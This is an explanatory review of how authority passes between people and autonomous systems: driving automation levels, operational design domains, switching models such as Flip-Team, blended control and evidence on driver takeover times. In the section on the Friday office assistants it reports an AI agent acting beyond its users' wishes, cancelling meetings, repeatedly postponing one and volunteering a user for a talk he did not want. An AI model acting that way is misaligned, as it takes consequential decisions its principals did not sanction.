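# Delegating Authority to Autonomous Systems: Control Transfer and the Widening of Operating Limits

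## What is handed over when a machine is given authority?

Delegating authority to an autonomous system means letting a machine take decisions or actions that a person would otherwise take or approve. Airliners have long flown on autopilot for hours at a time, and engineers now build ships, trains, farm robots and road vehicles that operate for a while with nobody at the controls. The public rules for road vehicles are especially detailed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

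A machine can gain authority in two ways. A person can temporarily hand it control, as a driver does when switching on a motorway driving feature and picking up a book. Or its developers and regulators can widen the conditions in which it may act alone, for instance by letting the same feature run at night. In both cases, everyday language can leave unclear what has been handed over. "The car is driving" can mean four things, each of which can be true without the others: the car is steering, it has permission to steer, it steers well enough, or its maker will be held responsible for a crash.

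### Control, authority, ability and responsibility

Control is steering a system's behaviour at a given moment by perceiving the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. Authority is the right to take a decision or action, regardless of who has the ability to do it. Ability includes both skill and resources such as time, so a driver with half a second to react lacks the ability to avoid most crashes, however well she drives. Responsibility is both a duty assigned beforehand and the blame or credit its holder receives afterwards. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues add autonomy and accountability to this list in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, and model how all of these depend on one another.

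Having control of a vehicle is different from having the authority to decide who controls it. In a cockpit, two pilots transfer control through a set spoken exchange in which one claims it and the other confirms. The co-pilot has control while flying, but the captain keeps the right to take it back at any moment. Similarly, a carmaker can let a machine steer but let only the driver decide when it starts steering.

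HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars from around 2010, designed its car to take over by itself in emergencies too sudden for any human to react. The driver kept the right to override the car, even though drivers were least able to use that right in such emergencies. The designers knowingly accepted this mismatch between ability and authority because the law of the time required that a driver could always overrule the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan question the principle behind such laws, commonly held by engineers, that the human must have final authority over the automation. They argue that whether the human should have it depends on the context, since human capabilities have limits and authority goes together with responsibility.

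Responsibility can stay put while control moves. Adaptive cruise control holds a car's speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. Under SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for automated driving, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver and is simply neglecting it. (Who would answer in court is a question for national law.)

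A handover can also leave nobody steering. This happens when the driver believes the car is steering but the software has already registered a handover to the driver. The opposite error, with both acting on the wheel at once, mostly irritates the driver. To prevent the first error, HAVEit's engineers used an interlock that kept the automation in control until there was a clear sign that the driver had taken over, such as force on the wheel or a pedal, or the press of a button.

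A sound assignment keeps these quantities in order. Counting each as a share of the task:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

No one should be held responsible for more than they had the authority to decide, or given authority over more than they can carry out. A car that did all the driving while its passenger took all the blame would be the most blatant violation. These limits are hard to maintain in practice because low sun or a film of water on a camera lens can reduce a machine's ability within a minute, while the permission written months earlier stays the same. Designers therefore attach conditions to the permission.

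### The operational design domain

The set of those conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34501, an international vocabulary for testing automated driving, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition in full. The definition covers environment, geography, time of day, and things that must be present or absent on the road. For example, an ODD can require a central barrier and exclude cyclists.

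A related standard, ISO 34503, sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery means the region, road, junctions, lanes and lane markings. Environmental conditions include wind, fog and rain, with rain graded in millimetres per hour. Dynamic elements are things that move, mainly other traffic. Skoglund and colleagues give a small example in a format that software can check. It specifies Sweden, right-hand traffic, and clearly marked lanes 2.8 metres wide, and it includes ordinary traffic lanes but no bus, tram or cycle lanes.

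An ODD can be restrictive, containing only the conditions it lists, or permissive, containing every condition it doesn't exclude. Skoglund and colleagues choose the restrictive form and regard the permissive form as more or less its inverse. They may well be right when it comes to writing code, but the choice matters more for authority. Suppose smoke from a burning field drifts across the road, and no engineer thought to mention smoke. A permissive ODD would allow the car to drive in it because of that oversight, while a restrictive ODD would not.

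An ODD is a fixed document, and the system has to compare current conditions, such as rain, with it. Automated valet parking, in which the driver gets out at the entrance and the car parks itself, has an ODD that covers a small area. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits such a car to 30 km/h. In normal operation, its parking feature may start or stop only in a parking space or a designated handover area, and only if the conditions there match the ODD. If a positioning error briefly places the car outside the car park, the trip may continue if the system then confirms that the car is inside.

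### The driving task and the SAE levels

Within its ODD, a system performs some or all of the driving task. The Commission distinguishes between operational and tactical functions. Operational functions are the small, continuous corrections of steering, braking and acceleration that keep a car in its lane and clear of the vehicle ahead. Tactical functions include deciding whether to overtake, signalling, and choosing a speed. Picking the destination is outside the driving task.

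Fallback is the response when the system can no longer do its task. Either a person resumes driving or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped or otherwise safer state. "Minimal" is relative, since a car stopped in a live motorway lane is stable but still in danger. Some newer UN drafts use the more modest phrase "mitigated risk condition", as in the *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

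SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to who performs the driving task and who provides the fallback. At level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and does everything else. At level 3, conditional automation, the system does the whole driving task inside its operational design domain (ODD). The person may look away but must stay ready to resume driving. At level 4, high automation, the system also provides its own fallback, so nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over.

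Authority increases sharply between levels 2 and 3 of driving automation. UN rules on driver assistance (published in EUR-Lex) describe level 2 systems as supporting the driver without replacing them. Only systems at levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from driving. The UN's rules of June 2026 require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026).

A level belongs to the feature in use, so one car can be at level 2 on a country road and at level 3 on the motorway an hour later. It describes the roles that the designers intended, not how well the feature drives, so a level 3 feature can drive badly and a level 2 feature can still need supervision even if it drives superbly. Lawyers have found the scale less useful than engineers have. Gillespie (2022), in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, reports that the English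 and Scottish Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consider the levels legally meaningless because, in their view, a vehicle is either autonomous or not.

### A motorway feature

A hypothetical car has a level 3 feature for motorways. The feature's ODD consists of roads with a barrier between the two directions, a dry surface, daylight and speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice means heavy traffic. Inside those limits, the feature keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance while the driver reads, but it is not allowed to change lanes.

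The example has a close legal counterpart in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. In the text from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the system has primary control of the car on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, and the original version set the same 60 km/h limit as the example. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020). Only the invented feature is restricted to dry roads and daylight.

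### Authorised power

An ODD specifies where and when a machine may act, but not which actions it may take there. Gillespie uses the term "authorised power" for the range of actions that a unit may take "without referring to a superior node". A node can be a person, a machine or a mixture of both. Each node has one superior, and a human team leader is at the top.

Repeated checks enforce the limit. When a node receives a task, it checks that the task falls within its authorised power. It then draws up several plans, predicts the consequences of each from a model of its surroundings, and ranks them. Before acting, it checks whether it may carry out the highest-ranked plan. If not, it tries another. If it may not carry out any of them, it enters a fail-safe mode and informs its superior.

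Suppose a lorry drops a crate in front of the motorway car. Swerving into the next lane ranks first, but the feature is not permitted to change lanes. Braking hard ranks next and is permitted, so the car brakes. The restriction may have prevented a gentler escape, but it lets the car's makers bound its behaviour in advance. This holds even if a learned and unpredictable component proposed the swerve, because the check comes after the proposal. Gillespie also discusses a care robot in an elderly person's home. It may bring medicine but may not force the person to take it, even if it is strong enough to do so, because that would be assault.

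The scheme has three weaknesses. First, the check relies on the node's own model of the situation, so a car whose sensors miss the rain will still pass its own check. Second, referring a decision upwards takes time. Gillespie notes that the human members of a team need enough time and information to make considered decisions. A warehouse manager may have minutes, but a driver on a motorway has seconds. Third, the case for the scheme rests on the logic of the architecture and a few short scenarios, and Gillespie reports no trial of whether people supervise such a team any better.

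### Trust and trustworthiness

Whoever hands over control has to rely on the machine, and Gillespie borrows two definitions that separate the person's trust from the machine's trustworthiness. Trust is the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. Trustworthiness is the "demonstrable likelihood that the system performs according to designed behavior". A person can trust a system more or less than it merits. A driver who naps while using a level 2 system trusts it too much, while one who grips the wheel throughout a traffic jam, even though a sound level 3 feature is driving, trusts it too little and gets no benefit from the authority that regulators have granted.

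Under the borrowed definition, a trustworthy system must also behave as designed under any set of conditions. The motorway feature can meet this requirement outside its ODD only by detecting that it is outside and then handing over or stopping, as it was designed to do. A million kilometres of good driving in dry weather would be poor evidence that it detects rain.

People need less trust in a system when its permissions are narrow. Gillespie thinks a team leader needs a very high level of trust in an AI system to accept responsibility for everything it might do on its own. The leader needs less trust if the system must check with a person before taking any action whose effects are in doubt or would exceed a set limit.

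### Two routes to more authority

On a dry afternoon, the driver of the motorway car joins a slow queue and presses a button. The system confirms that the road, light and speed are within its operational design domain (ODD) and takes control. Twenty minutes later, at 50 km/h, it starts to rain. The rain is taking conditions outside the ODD, so the system issues a takeover request, which tells the driver to resume control (UN rules call it a transition demand). The driver puts down a book and takes the wheel, and the system disengages. If the driver had not responded, the car would have brought itself to a minimal risk condition.

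This is control transfer. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres every second, so the driver and the machine have to complete the transfer in seconds. They do so within limits that someone else set long before, and the shower does not change those limits.

ODD extension changes the limits themselves. Suppose drivers complain that they lose the feature in every shower, and the manufacturer proposes to extend the ODD from dry roads to rain of up to 2.5 millimetres an hour. This changes only one entry, but water lengthens braking distances, blurs cameras and makes lane markings harder to see, so it affects the assumptions behind the other entries, including the 60 km/h ceiling. Skoglund and colleagues want developers to handle an ODD like any other safety document, recording each change with its reasons and approvals, reviewing whether it creates new risks, and analysing its effect on the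 safety of the system. For automated parking, the Commission already requires manufacturers to have a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. This work and the regulator's subsequent consent take months and don't involve drivers.

Extending the conditions in which a system may operate can also extend the actions it is permitted to take. The *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157* (2022, GlobalAutoRegs) raised the maximum speed for automated lane keeping to 130 km/h and also allowed the system to change lanes.

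A botched transfer of control endangers one car and the people near it on one occasion, while mistakenly extending the operating limits sends every car of that type into rain it cannot handle. Because that rain now counts as approved, the cars do not ask their drivers to take over.

The routes also affect each other. After the extension, the motorway car no longer requests a takeover at the first drops of rain, but when the rain exceeds the new limit and the road is already wet. The driver will have to take over because of rain less often than before, but in worse weather.

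## By what rule should control pass between person and machine?

The motorway car issues a takeover request when rain takes conditions outside its operational design domain. That rule is easy to check, but it applies equally to alert and sleeping drivers, and it can give control to a driver who will handle the rain worse than the car would. A finer rule would depend on who is likely to drive better over the next minute and on the risk of the transfer itself.

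### Fixed allocation

The older approach is to divide the work in advance. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets out these levels in a table. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the operator. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the operator.

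A single number describes many systems badly, because a machine can do one part of a job alone and leave another part entirely to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore considered acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out as four separate functions. A hospital monitor might collect and analyse a patient's readings but leave the choice of drug to a doctor. Parasuraman and his colleagues would judge an allocation mainly by its effect on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

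Both schemes help a designer plan a system, but neither can determine who should act at a given moment, because the relevant facts change after the design is finished. At Level 6, for example, someone has to choose the length of the veto period, and ten seconds may suit an operator at the console but is useless to one who has stepped away. Gao and colleagues also report Shneiderman's objection that the single scale is oversimplified and potentially dangerous because more automation on it always means less human control. He would measure the two separately. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

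### Asking, waiting, acting and buying time

Under adjustable autonomy, a system adjusts its own degree of independence to the situation. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe developed a rule for this in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002) while running software assistants for their own research group in California. Each member had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Its most frequent and difficult decision was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but questions interrupted the user's work, and colleagues could be sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for a reply.

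In the first version, once Friday had decided to ask, it waited indefinitely. The designers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues blamed the rigid choice between asking and acting. They replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence in which the machine may ask, wait, act or buy time by postponing the event. In their notation, H(5)A means "give the decision to the human for five minutes, then let the agent decide". The machine chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility. If party e decides at time t, the utility is

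Q(e, t) − W(t)

where Q is the expected quality of that party's decision and W is the cost of having waited until then. The machine weights this figure by the probability that a reply arrives at time t, and adds up the results over all possible times.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 20 points more than Friday's, and each minute of waiting subtracts one point. Users at their workstations replied in five minutes on average, so asking them gains 15 points. Users carrying a handheld computer took an hour on average, so asking them loses 40. Friday should therefore ask a user at a workstation, but make the same decision itself when the user is carrying a handheld.

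A machine that has asked its user to decide should take the decision back once the expected harm of waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement. If every minute of waiting does the same harm, and a reply is as likely in one minute as in the next, this comparison never changes, so a machine that was right to ask is right to wait indefinitely. In other cases, each minute does more harm than the last. Ten people in a meeting room lose patience faster as time passes, so Friday should eventually decide.

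Postponing a meeting is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and one who is out of reach won't use it. Each postponement also annoys the other participants more than the last. Scerri and colleagues prove that no single strategy, and no fixed number of postponements, is best in every setting.

The designers implemented the rule as a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty, which let the system plan ahead for possible replies and silences. The system ran around the clock for several months and made many thousands of decisions about when to ask. The designers judged those decisions consistently sensible, though Tambe and Pynadath were themselves among the users. Some users still wanted firm limits, so the designers let them forbid or require certain actions, regardless of the calculation's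 result.

### Flip-Team

A moving car can't pause while control changes hands. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) studies control transfer in moving systems with a model called Flip-Team. The model divides time into short steps. At each step, either the person or the machine has control, never both, and each can act or stay idle.

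While the person has control, it passes to the machine only if both act. The model therefore gives the machine no way to take control on its own, even in an emergency. While the machine has control, it passes to the person with certainty if both act. If only the person acts, this is an override, which succeeds with probability p. If only the machine acts, it keeps control.

The person and the machine both act to minimise the same total cost. One part is the running cost of having either in control, such as error and effort. The other is the cost of switching, which is h when the person acts and a when the machine does. The term h stands for the mental load of turning to the task. The method works backwards from the final step and compares the future cost with each party in control.

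Suppose the machine has control, and let D be the expected saving if the person had it instead. With h = 2 and a = 1, the table gives the cost of each combination relative to no change, so a negative number is a saving.

| Who acts | Cost relative to no change | p = 0.9, D = 5 | p = 0.25, D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine asks, person stays idle | a | 1 | 1 |
| Person overrides alone | h − pD | −2.5 | 0.75 |
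| Both agree on a handover | h + a − D | −2 | −2 |

With an attentive supervisor (p = 0.9), a lone override is better than no change once D exceeds h/p, which is 2.22. For D between 2.22 and 10, the person should take over alone, because involving the machine adds a one-point penalty and little certainty. Once D exceeds a/(1 − p), which is 10, the added certainty outweighs that penalty and an agreed handover is best.

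With an inattentive supervisor (p = 0.25), a lone override beats no change only when D exceeds 8. An agreed handover beats no change once D exceeds h + a, which is 3, and remains the better option at all higher values, so a lone override is never the best choice. When p is below h/(h + a), here two thirds, a machine that waits for its supervisor to step in will keep control when it should have given it up. An inattentive supervisor therefore needs a machine that requests a handover. A driver absorbed in a book has a p close to zero, which is why a level 3 car must issue takeover requests.

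Switching costs also stop control from bouncing back and forth. Once the person has control, it should return to the machine only when the machine's advantage reaches h + a (3 points). Between that threshold and the one for the person to take over, whoever has control keeps it.

The paper on switching defines p as the likelihood that the person exercises the right to override. A companion paper, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), defines it as the probability that an attempted override succeeds, which a slow interface might reduce. The formula h − pD fits the second definition, because the person incurs h whether or not the attempt works. A driver who never looks up from her book makes no attempt, so she does not incur h. The expected cost under the first definition should therefore be p(h − D), and relying on the driver to override becomes better than no change as soon as D exceeds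 2, even at p = 0.25. An agreed handover becomes better than relying on her at D = 3.33 if she is inattentive and at D = 12 if she is attentive. The advice to ask an inattentive supervisor sooner still holds, but the claim that a lone override is never best for her does not.

Flip-Team also assumes that an agreed handover works. If the driver answered only half of the requests and the costs stayed the same, asking would be worthwhile only when D is above 6. Unlike Banik and Hovakimyan, Scerri and colleagues allow for unanswered requests.

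### An error in the switching theorem

The theorem that turns these costs into a policy contains a mistake that affects the inattentive supervisor. Under the theorem, the machine should keep control whenever D is below h/p. At p = 0.25 that limit is 8, but an agreed handover is already worthwhile from D = 3. At D = 5, for example, the paper's own cost table shows that the handover loses 3 points and saves 5, so leaving the machine in control wastes 2.

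The mistake is in the proof, for which the paper on switching cites the earlier *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025). *Flip Co-op* compares an agreed handover with a lone override but not with leaving control unchanged, and the companion paper of 2026 repeats the omission. The omission makes no difference when p is above h/(h + a), so the results for p = 0.9 stand. When p is lower, the theorem wrongly leaves the machine in control whenever D lies between h + a and h/p. Requiring that D also be below h + a for the machine to keep control would correct the theorem.

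The mistake matters most when the supervisor is least attentive, because h/p grows as p falls. At p = 0.1, the machine would not request a handover until D reached 20. An engineer using Flip-Team should pick the lowest entry in the cost table at each step instead of following the theorem.

### The quadrotor simulation

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the policy on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to descend to a set altitude. Each run lasted 30 steps of a tenth of a second. The "human" was a second control program, tuned to correct errors faster but at greater cost. With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold for p was 0.6. They set p at 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next thirteen and 0.4 for the last eight.

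Over 1,000 runs, Flip-Team had an average cost of 40.5, which is 6% lower than with the simulated human always in control (43.2) and 11% lower than with the machine always in control (45.6). Banik and Hovakimyan claim reductions of 35% and 47% in their conclusion, but their results table contradicts those figures.

A simpler rule, which gave control to the human whenever the error passed a set limit, did worst, at 55.3. The paper suggests that this rule caused unnecessary switches, but the number of switches can't explain the result, because the rule switched only 0.92 times per run on average while Flip-Team switched 1.8 times. The paper's description of the computed policy is also puzzling. It says that when the machine is in control, the human attempts lone overrides from early in the run, when p is 0.3, although by the paper's own threshold a lone override can't be best when p is below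 0.6.

The companion paper adds a simulated car keeping its lane at 15 metres per second. Flip-Team cut a bound on the worst-case cost by about 19% compared with leaving the machine in control throughout, and by about 1% compared with leaving the human in control. Nearly all of the gain over the machine therefore came from using the better controller, the human, rather than from switching.

These tests involved no real operators. Banik and Hovakimyan chose the values of p by hand and left calibration on real operators to future work. It also seems unlikely that a person's attention would rise and then fall again within a three-second descent. The simulations show how the policy behaves under its own assumptions, but whether people fit those assumptions is still unknown.

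### Blended commands

Switching gives control to one party at a time. Blending combines the commands of both, and designers of assistive devices often prefer it. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula:

final command = (1 − α) × human command + α × machine command

The parameter α sets how control is shared, from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. It can stay fixed or change from moment to moment, for example when an obstacle comes near. In one surveyed system, the user steers a robotic arm with a joystick or a sip-and-puff tube, and α depends on how confident the system is about what the user wants. Someone who can give only slow or noisy commands may get a much steadier arm this way, without ever giving up all control.

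Blending relies on guessing the person's intention correctly, because after a wrong guess the person has to work against the machine to control the arm. Farhadi and colleagues describe three ways of guessing. A program can keep a running probability for each possible goal, which depends on good starting assumptions. It can learn patterns from recorded movements or muscle signals, though this works poorly for intentions that were absent from its training data. It can also reason from an explicit model of how people pursue goals, in which case the guess is only as good as the model.

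Blending two good commands can produce a bad one. Suppose a crate lies in the road, and the driver steers ten degrees left while the car steers ten degrees right. Either command alone would avoid the crate, but at α = 0.5 they average to zero and the car hits it.

Blending also requires the person to keep supplying commands. Banik and Hovakimyan object that this tires operators and makes it hard for them to supervise long or multiple tasks. The objection matters little for a prosthetic hand, which its wearer wants to move anyway, but it is decisive for the motorway car because a driver who must keep steering can't read.

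### Learning when to defer

Designers can also let a program learn the rule from past cases. In a method called learning to defer, the program learns both how to decide and which cases to leave to a person. The first version of Friday worked this way. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen features of the situation and the action the user preferred. It used these records to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and used the answers to build a second tree that determined when to ask.

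Early tests went well, but in daily use Friday generalised too far from a few examples. It cancelled a meeting between Tambe and the division director, and it volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. The trees reflected users' past preferences but did not account for how much harm a wrong action would do or how long colleagues would have to wait for an answer.

Scerri and colleagues accept that Friday might eventually have learned all this, but only from a very large amount of data. They think a learned rule can work well where response times and the cost of delay vary little from case to case. Such a rule might suit an office that sorts similar claims during fixed hours. A supervisor who tires over a shift is a harder case, because the program learned when to defer to her from decisions she made while fresh.

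### Estimating competence in time

All of these methods except fixed allocation assume that somebody can estimate, in time to act, how well each party would do. Friday had good conditions for this. Meetings recur, so its designers could learn typical response times, and an error of a minute or two rarely mattered. On the road, the estimate has to be ready within seconds, and the driver may never have faced the situation before.

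Flip-Team's estimate of the person is particularly weak. Banik and Hovakimyan propose to estimate p as the share of steps in which the person overrode the machine, counting only steps in which the machine had control and did not ask for a handover. But a careful supervisor has no reason to override a machine that is driving well, so her estimated p would fall towards zero and the system would start sending alerts to someone who was already watching.

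Their running version has the same flaw and reacts faster. At each step it keeps a fraction of the old estimate and adds a little only if the person has just overridden the machine. If that fraction is 0.9, an estimate of 0.9 drops below two thirds after three steps without an override, or 0.3 seconds at the quadrotor's pace. To tell whether a driver is paying attention, designers need evidence other than overrides, such as where the driver is looking.

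The machine's competence is no easier to estimate. D is the difference between two forecasts, and the machine makes both from its own sensor data. A wet camera lens that makes the car drive worse also makes it worse at noticing the decline, so the estimate is least reliable when the decision to hand over matters most.

Indirect evidence also counts against the assumption. Gao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which combinations of people and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The combinations gained more in creating content than in making decisions. If a pair could reliably tell which member was better at each moment, and each was sometimes better, the pair should outperform both members, provided that switching caused little disruption. The analysis covered many kinds of collaboration, not just transfers of control,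 so it can't refute any particular switching rule. Still, the designer of a new rule should have to show that its estimates are good enough, because the results so far give little reason to assume they are.

Fast systems are safer when they depend on fewer estimates. The motorway car follows the pattern H(t)A, in which it asks the driver to take over, waits for a set time and then brings itself to a minimal risk condition. A fixed time limit worked badly for Friday because Friday often took the wrong action when the time ran out, such as cancelling a meeting. A car that can stop safely doesn't have to work out whether it drives better than its owner, though it will sometimes interrupt the driver or stop when it could have carried on. The waiting time still has to suit the person, but engineers can set it beforehand from measurements of how quickly drivers resume control.

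## Can a person take control back in time?

How quickly drivers resume control depends on what counts as resuming it. A driver can have both hands on the wheel before she knows why she needs to take over, and she can start to brake before she is able to do it well.

### From the request to stable control

Suppose the motorway car is travelling at 60 km/h and its driver is reading when the rain begins. A takeover might go as follows, though the times are invented and some stages overlap in practice.

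| Time after the request | What the driver does | Distance at a constant 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hears the takeover request | 0 m |
| 0.8 s | Looks up at the road | 13 m |
| 1.8 s | Drops the book and takes the wheel | 30 m |
| 2.5 s | Realises that the road is wet and the car ahead is slowing | 42 m |
| 3 s | Brakes or steers for the first time | 50 m |
| 12 s | Drives steadily at a safe distance | 200 m |

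Most researchers measure takeover time as the time to the first braking or steering, but the definition varies. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, explain that the international standard, ISO 21959, ends takeover time at "the start of manual driving", which some researchers take to mean a hand on the wheel or the press of a button. Liang and colleagues prefer to end it at the first conscious input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%.

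A driver's first movements in a takeover are close to reflexes. In studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready varied little between situations. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) similarly reports that drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and switched modes faster, but that awareness explained little additional variation in their takeover times. A hand on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver is ready to take control.

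After reacting, drivers need more time to bring the car under good control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured both times in a simulator experiment with 30 people and found a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds. The gap to the car ahead and that car's acceleration affected the control time but had no significant effect on the reaction time.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from level 2 systems on real roads. They kept the 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. They measured danger by time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these,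 the lowest time-to-collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. When drivers braked, average time-to-collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

Part of this result follows from the choice of cases, since a closing gap keeps closing until someone brakes hard enough. A lower time-to-collision is also not necessarily dangerous. But these drivers had an advantage over level 3 drivers because they were supposed to be watching the road. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had begun to act before the system disengaged.

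### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of research on takeover times. It compiles 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 60 km/h, a car covers 45 metres in that average time.

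Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence about causes. Each of the last three effects in the table is based on five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| A handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| A hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
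| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |

The time budget is the time between the request and the point at which the automation reaches its limit. Drivers with a longer time budget took longer to take over, probably because they used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Takeover time therefore reflects motivation as well as ability, and a slow response on an empty road doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have responded faster. A fast response can also be a poor one, and Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers under time pressure or mental load reacted quickly but braked or steered too hard.

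The average time drivers take to regain control is not a safe minimum, since many drivers need longer. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis is unsuitable for deciding what time budget is safe. Yet *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in 2025, describes the average, 2.72 seconds, as the time generally considered the minimum for regaining control safely.

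Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and resumed control when prompted. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at 70 mph (113 km/h), according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres during the slowest response. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

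Nobody in that experiment was in a hurry, so the 25.7 seconds may reflect the lack of urgency more than what the driver could do. Eriksson and Stanton's main objection still stands, which is that research on control transitions had come to rely on mean or median values, even though half of all drivers are slower than the median. The problem gets worse in difficult conditions, because the spread of takeover times rises with their mean (Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82). Eriksson also warned that a seven-second lead time, borrowed from research on emergencies, could cause swerving and harsh braking in routine handovers.

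Experiments have commonly given drivers a time budget of seven seconds. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, cite evidence that this is too short for many drivers, and recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended budgets leave 6.00 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, which ends with the driver's first input. More than two thirds of the recommended budget is therefore for what happens after that input, with some margin for slow drivers.

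### What the experiments leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car, and it is unclear whether this makes the measured reaction times too long or too short. People may react more slowly in a simulator because they can't get hurt, and Liang and colleagues calculate an average reaction time of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported.

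A more serious problem is that participants know a takeover is coming. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a driving simulator study at Delft, participants received a briefing on what the automation could and couldn't do, then got each request between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation had taken over. *Highly automated driving*, another simulator study, gave drivers a practice session before the main drive and eight seconds to respond. Eriksson and Stanton's participants received a request every 30 to 45 seconds. An owner on a real motorway might read for an hour before a request, and her last takeover might have been a month ago.

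In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people repeatedly. Some participants never responded, and the mean times don't include them. The analysis also leaves out drowsiness and the length of the automated drive, because many papers didn't record them.

These omissions all concern the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from extreme cases beyond even the 99.999th percentile of takeover times, such as a driver who is asleep. An experiment with 26 people cannot measure how often such cases occur.

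### The UN's ten-second rule

A safe design shouldn't need every driver to be quick. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, requires the system to keep driving after it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. The system may slow the car, but it must still respond to traffic and be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle by itself. In many simulator studies, by contrast, the driver gets the request a few seconds before reaching an obstruction and has to deal with it.

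When the system must issue the demand depends on the cause. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. Bad weather, roadworks and missing lane markings count as unplanned events, and the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects them. The same applies to any failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

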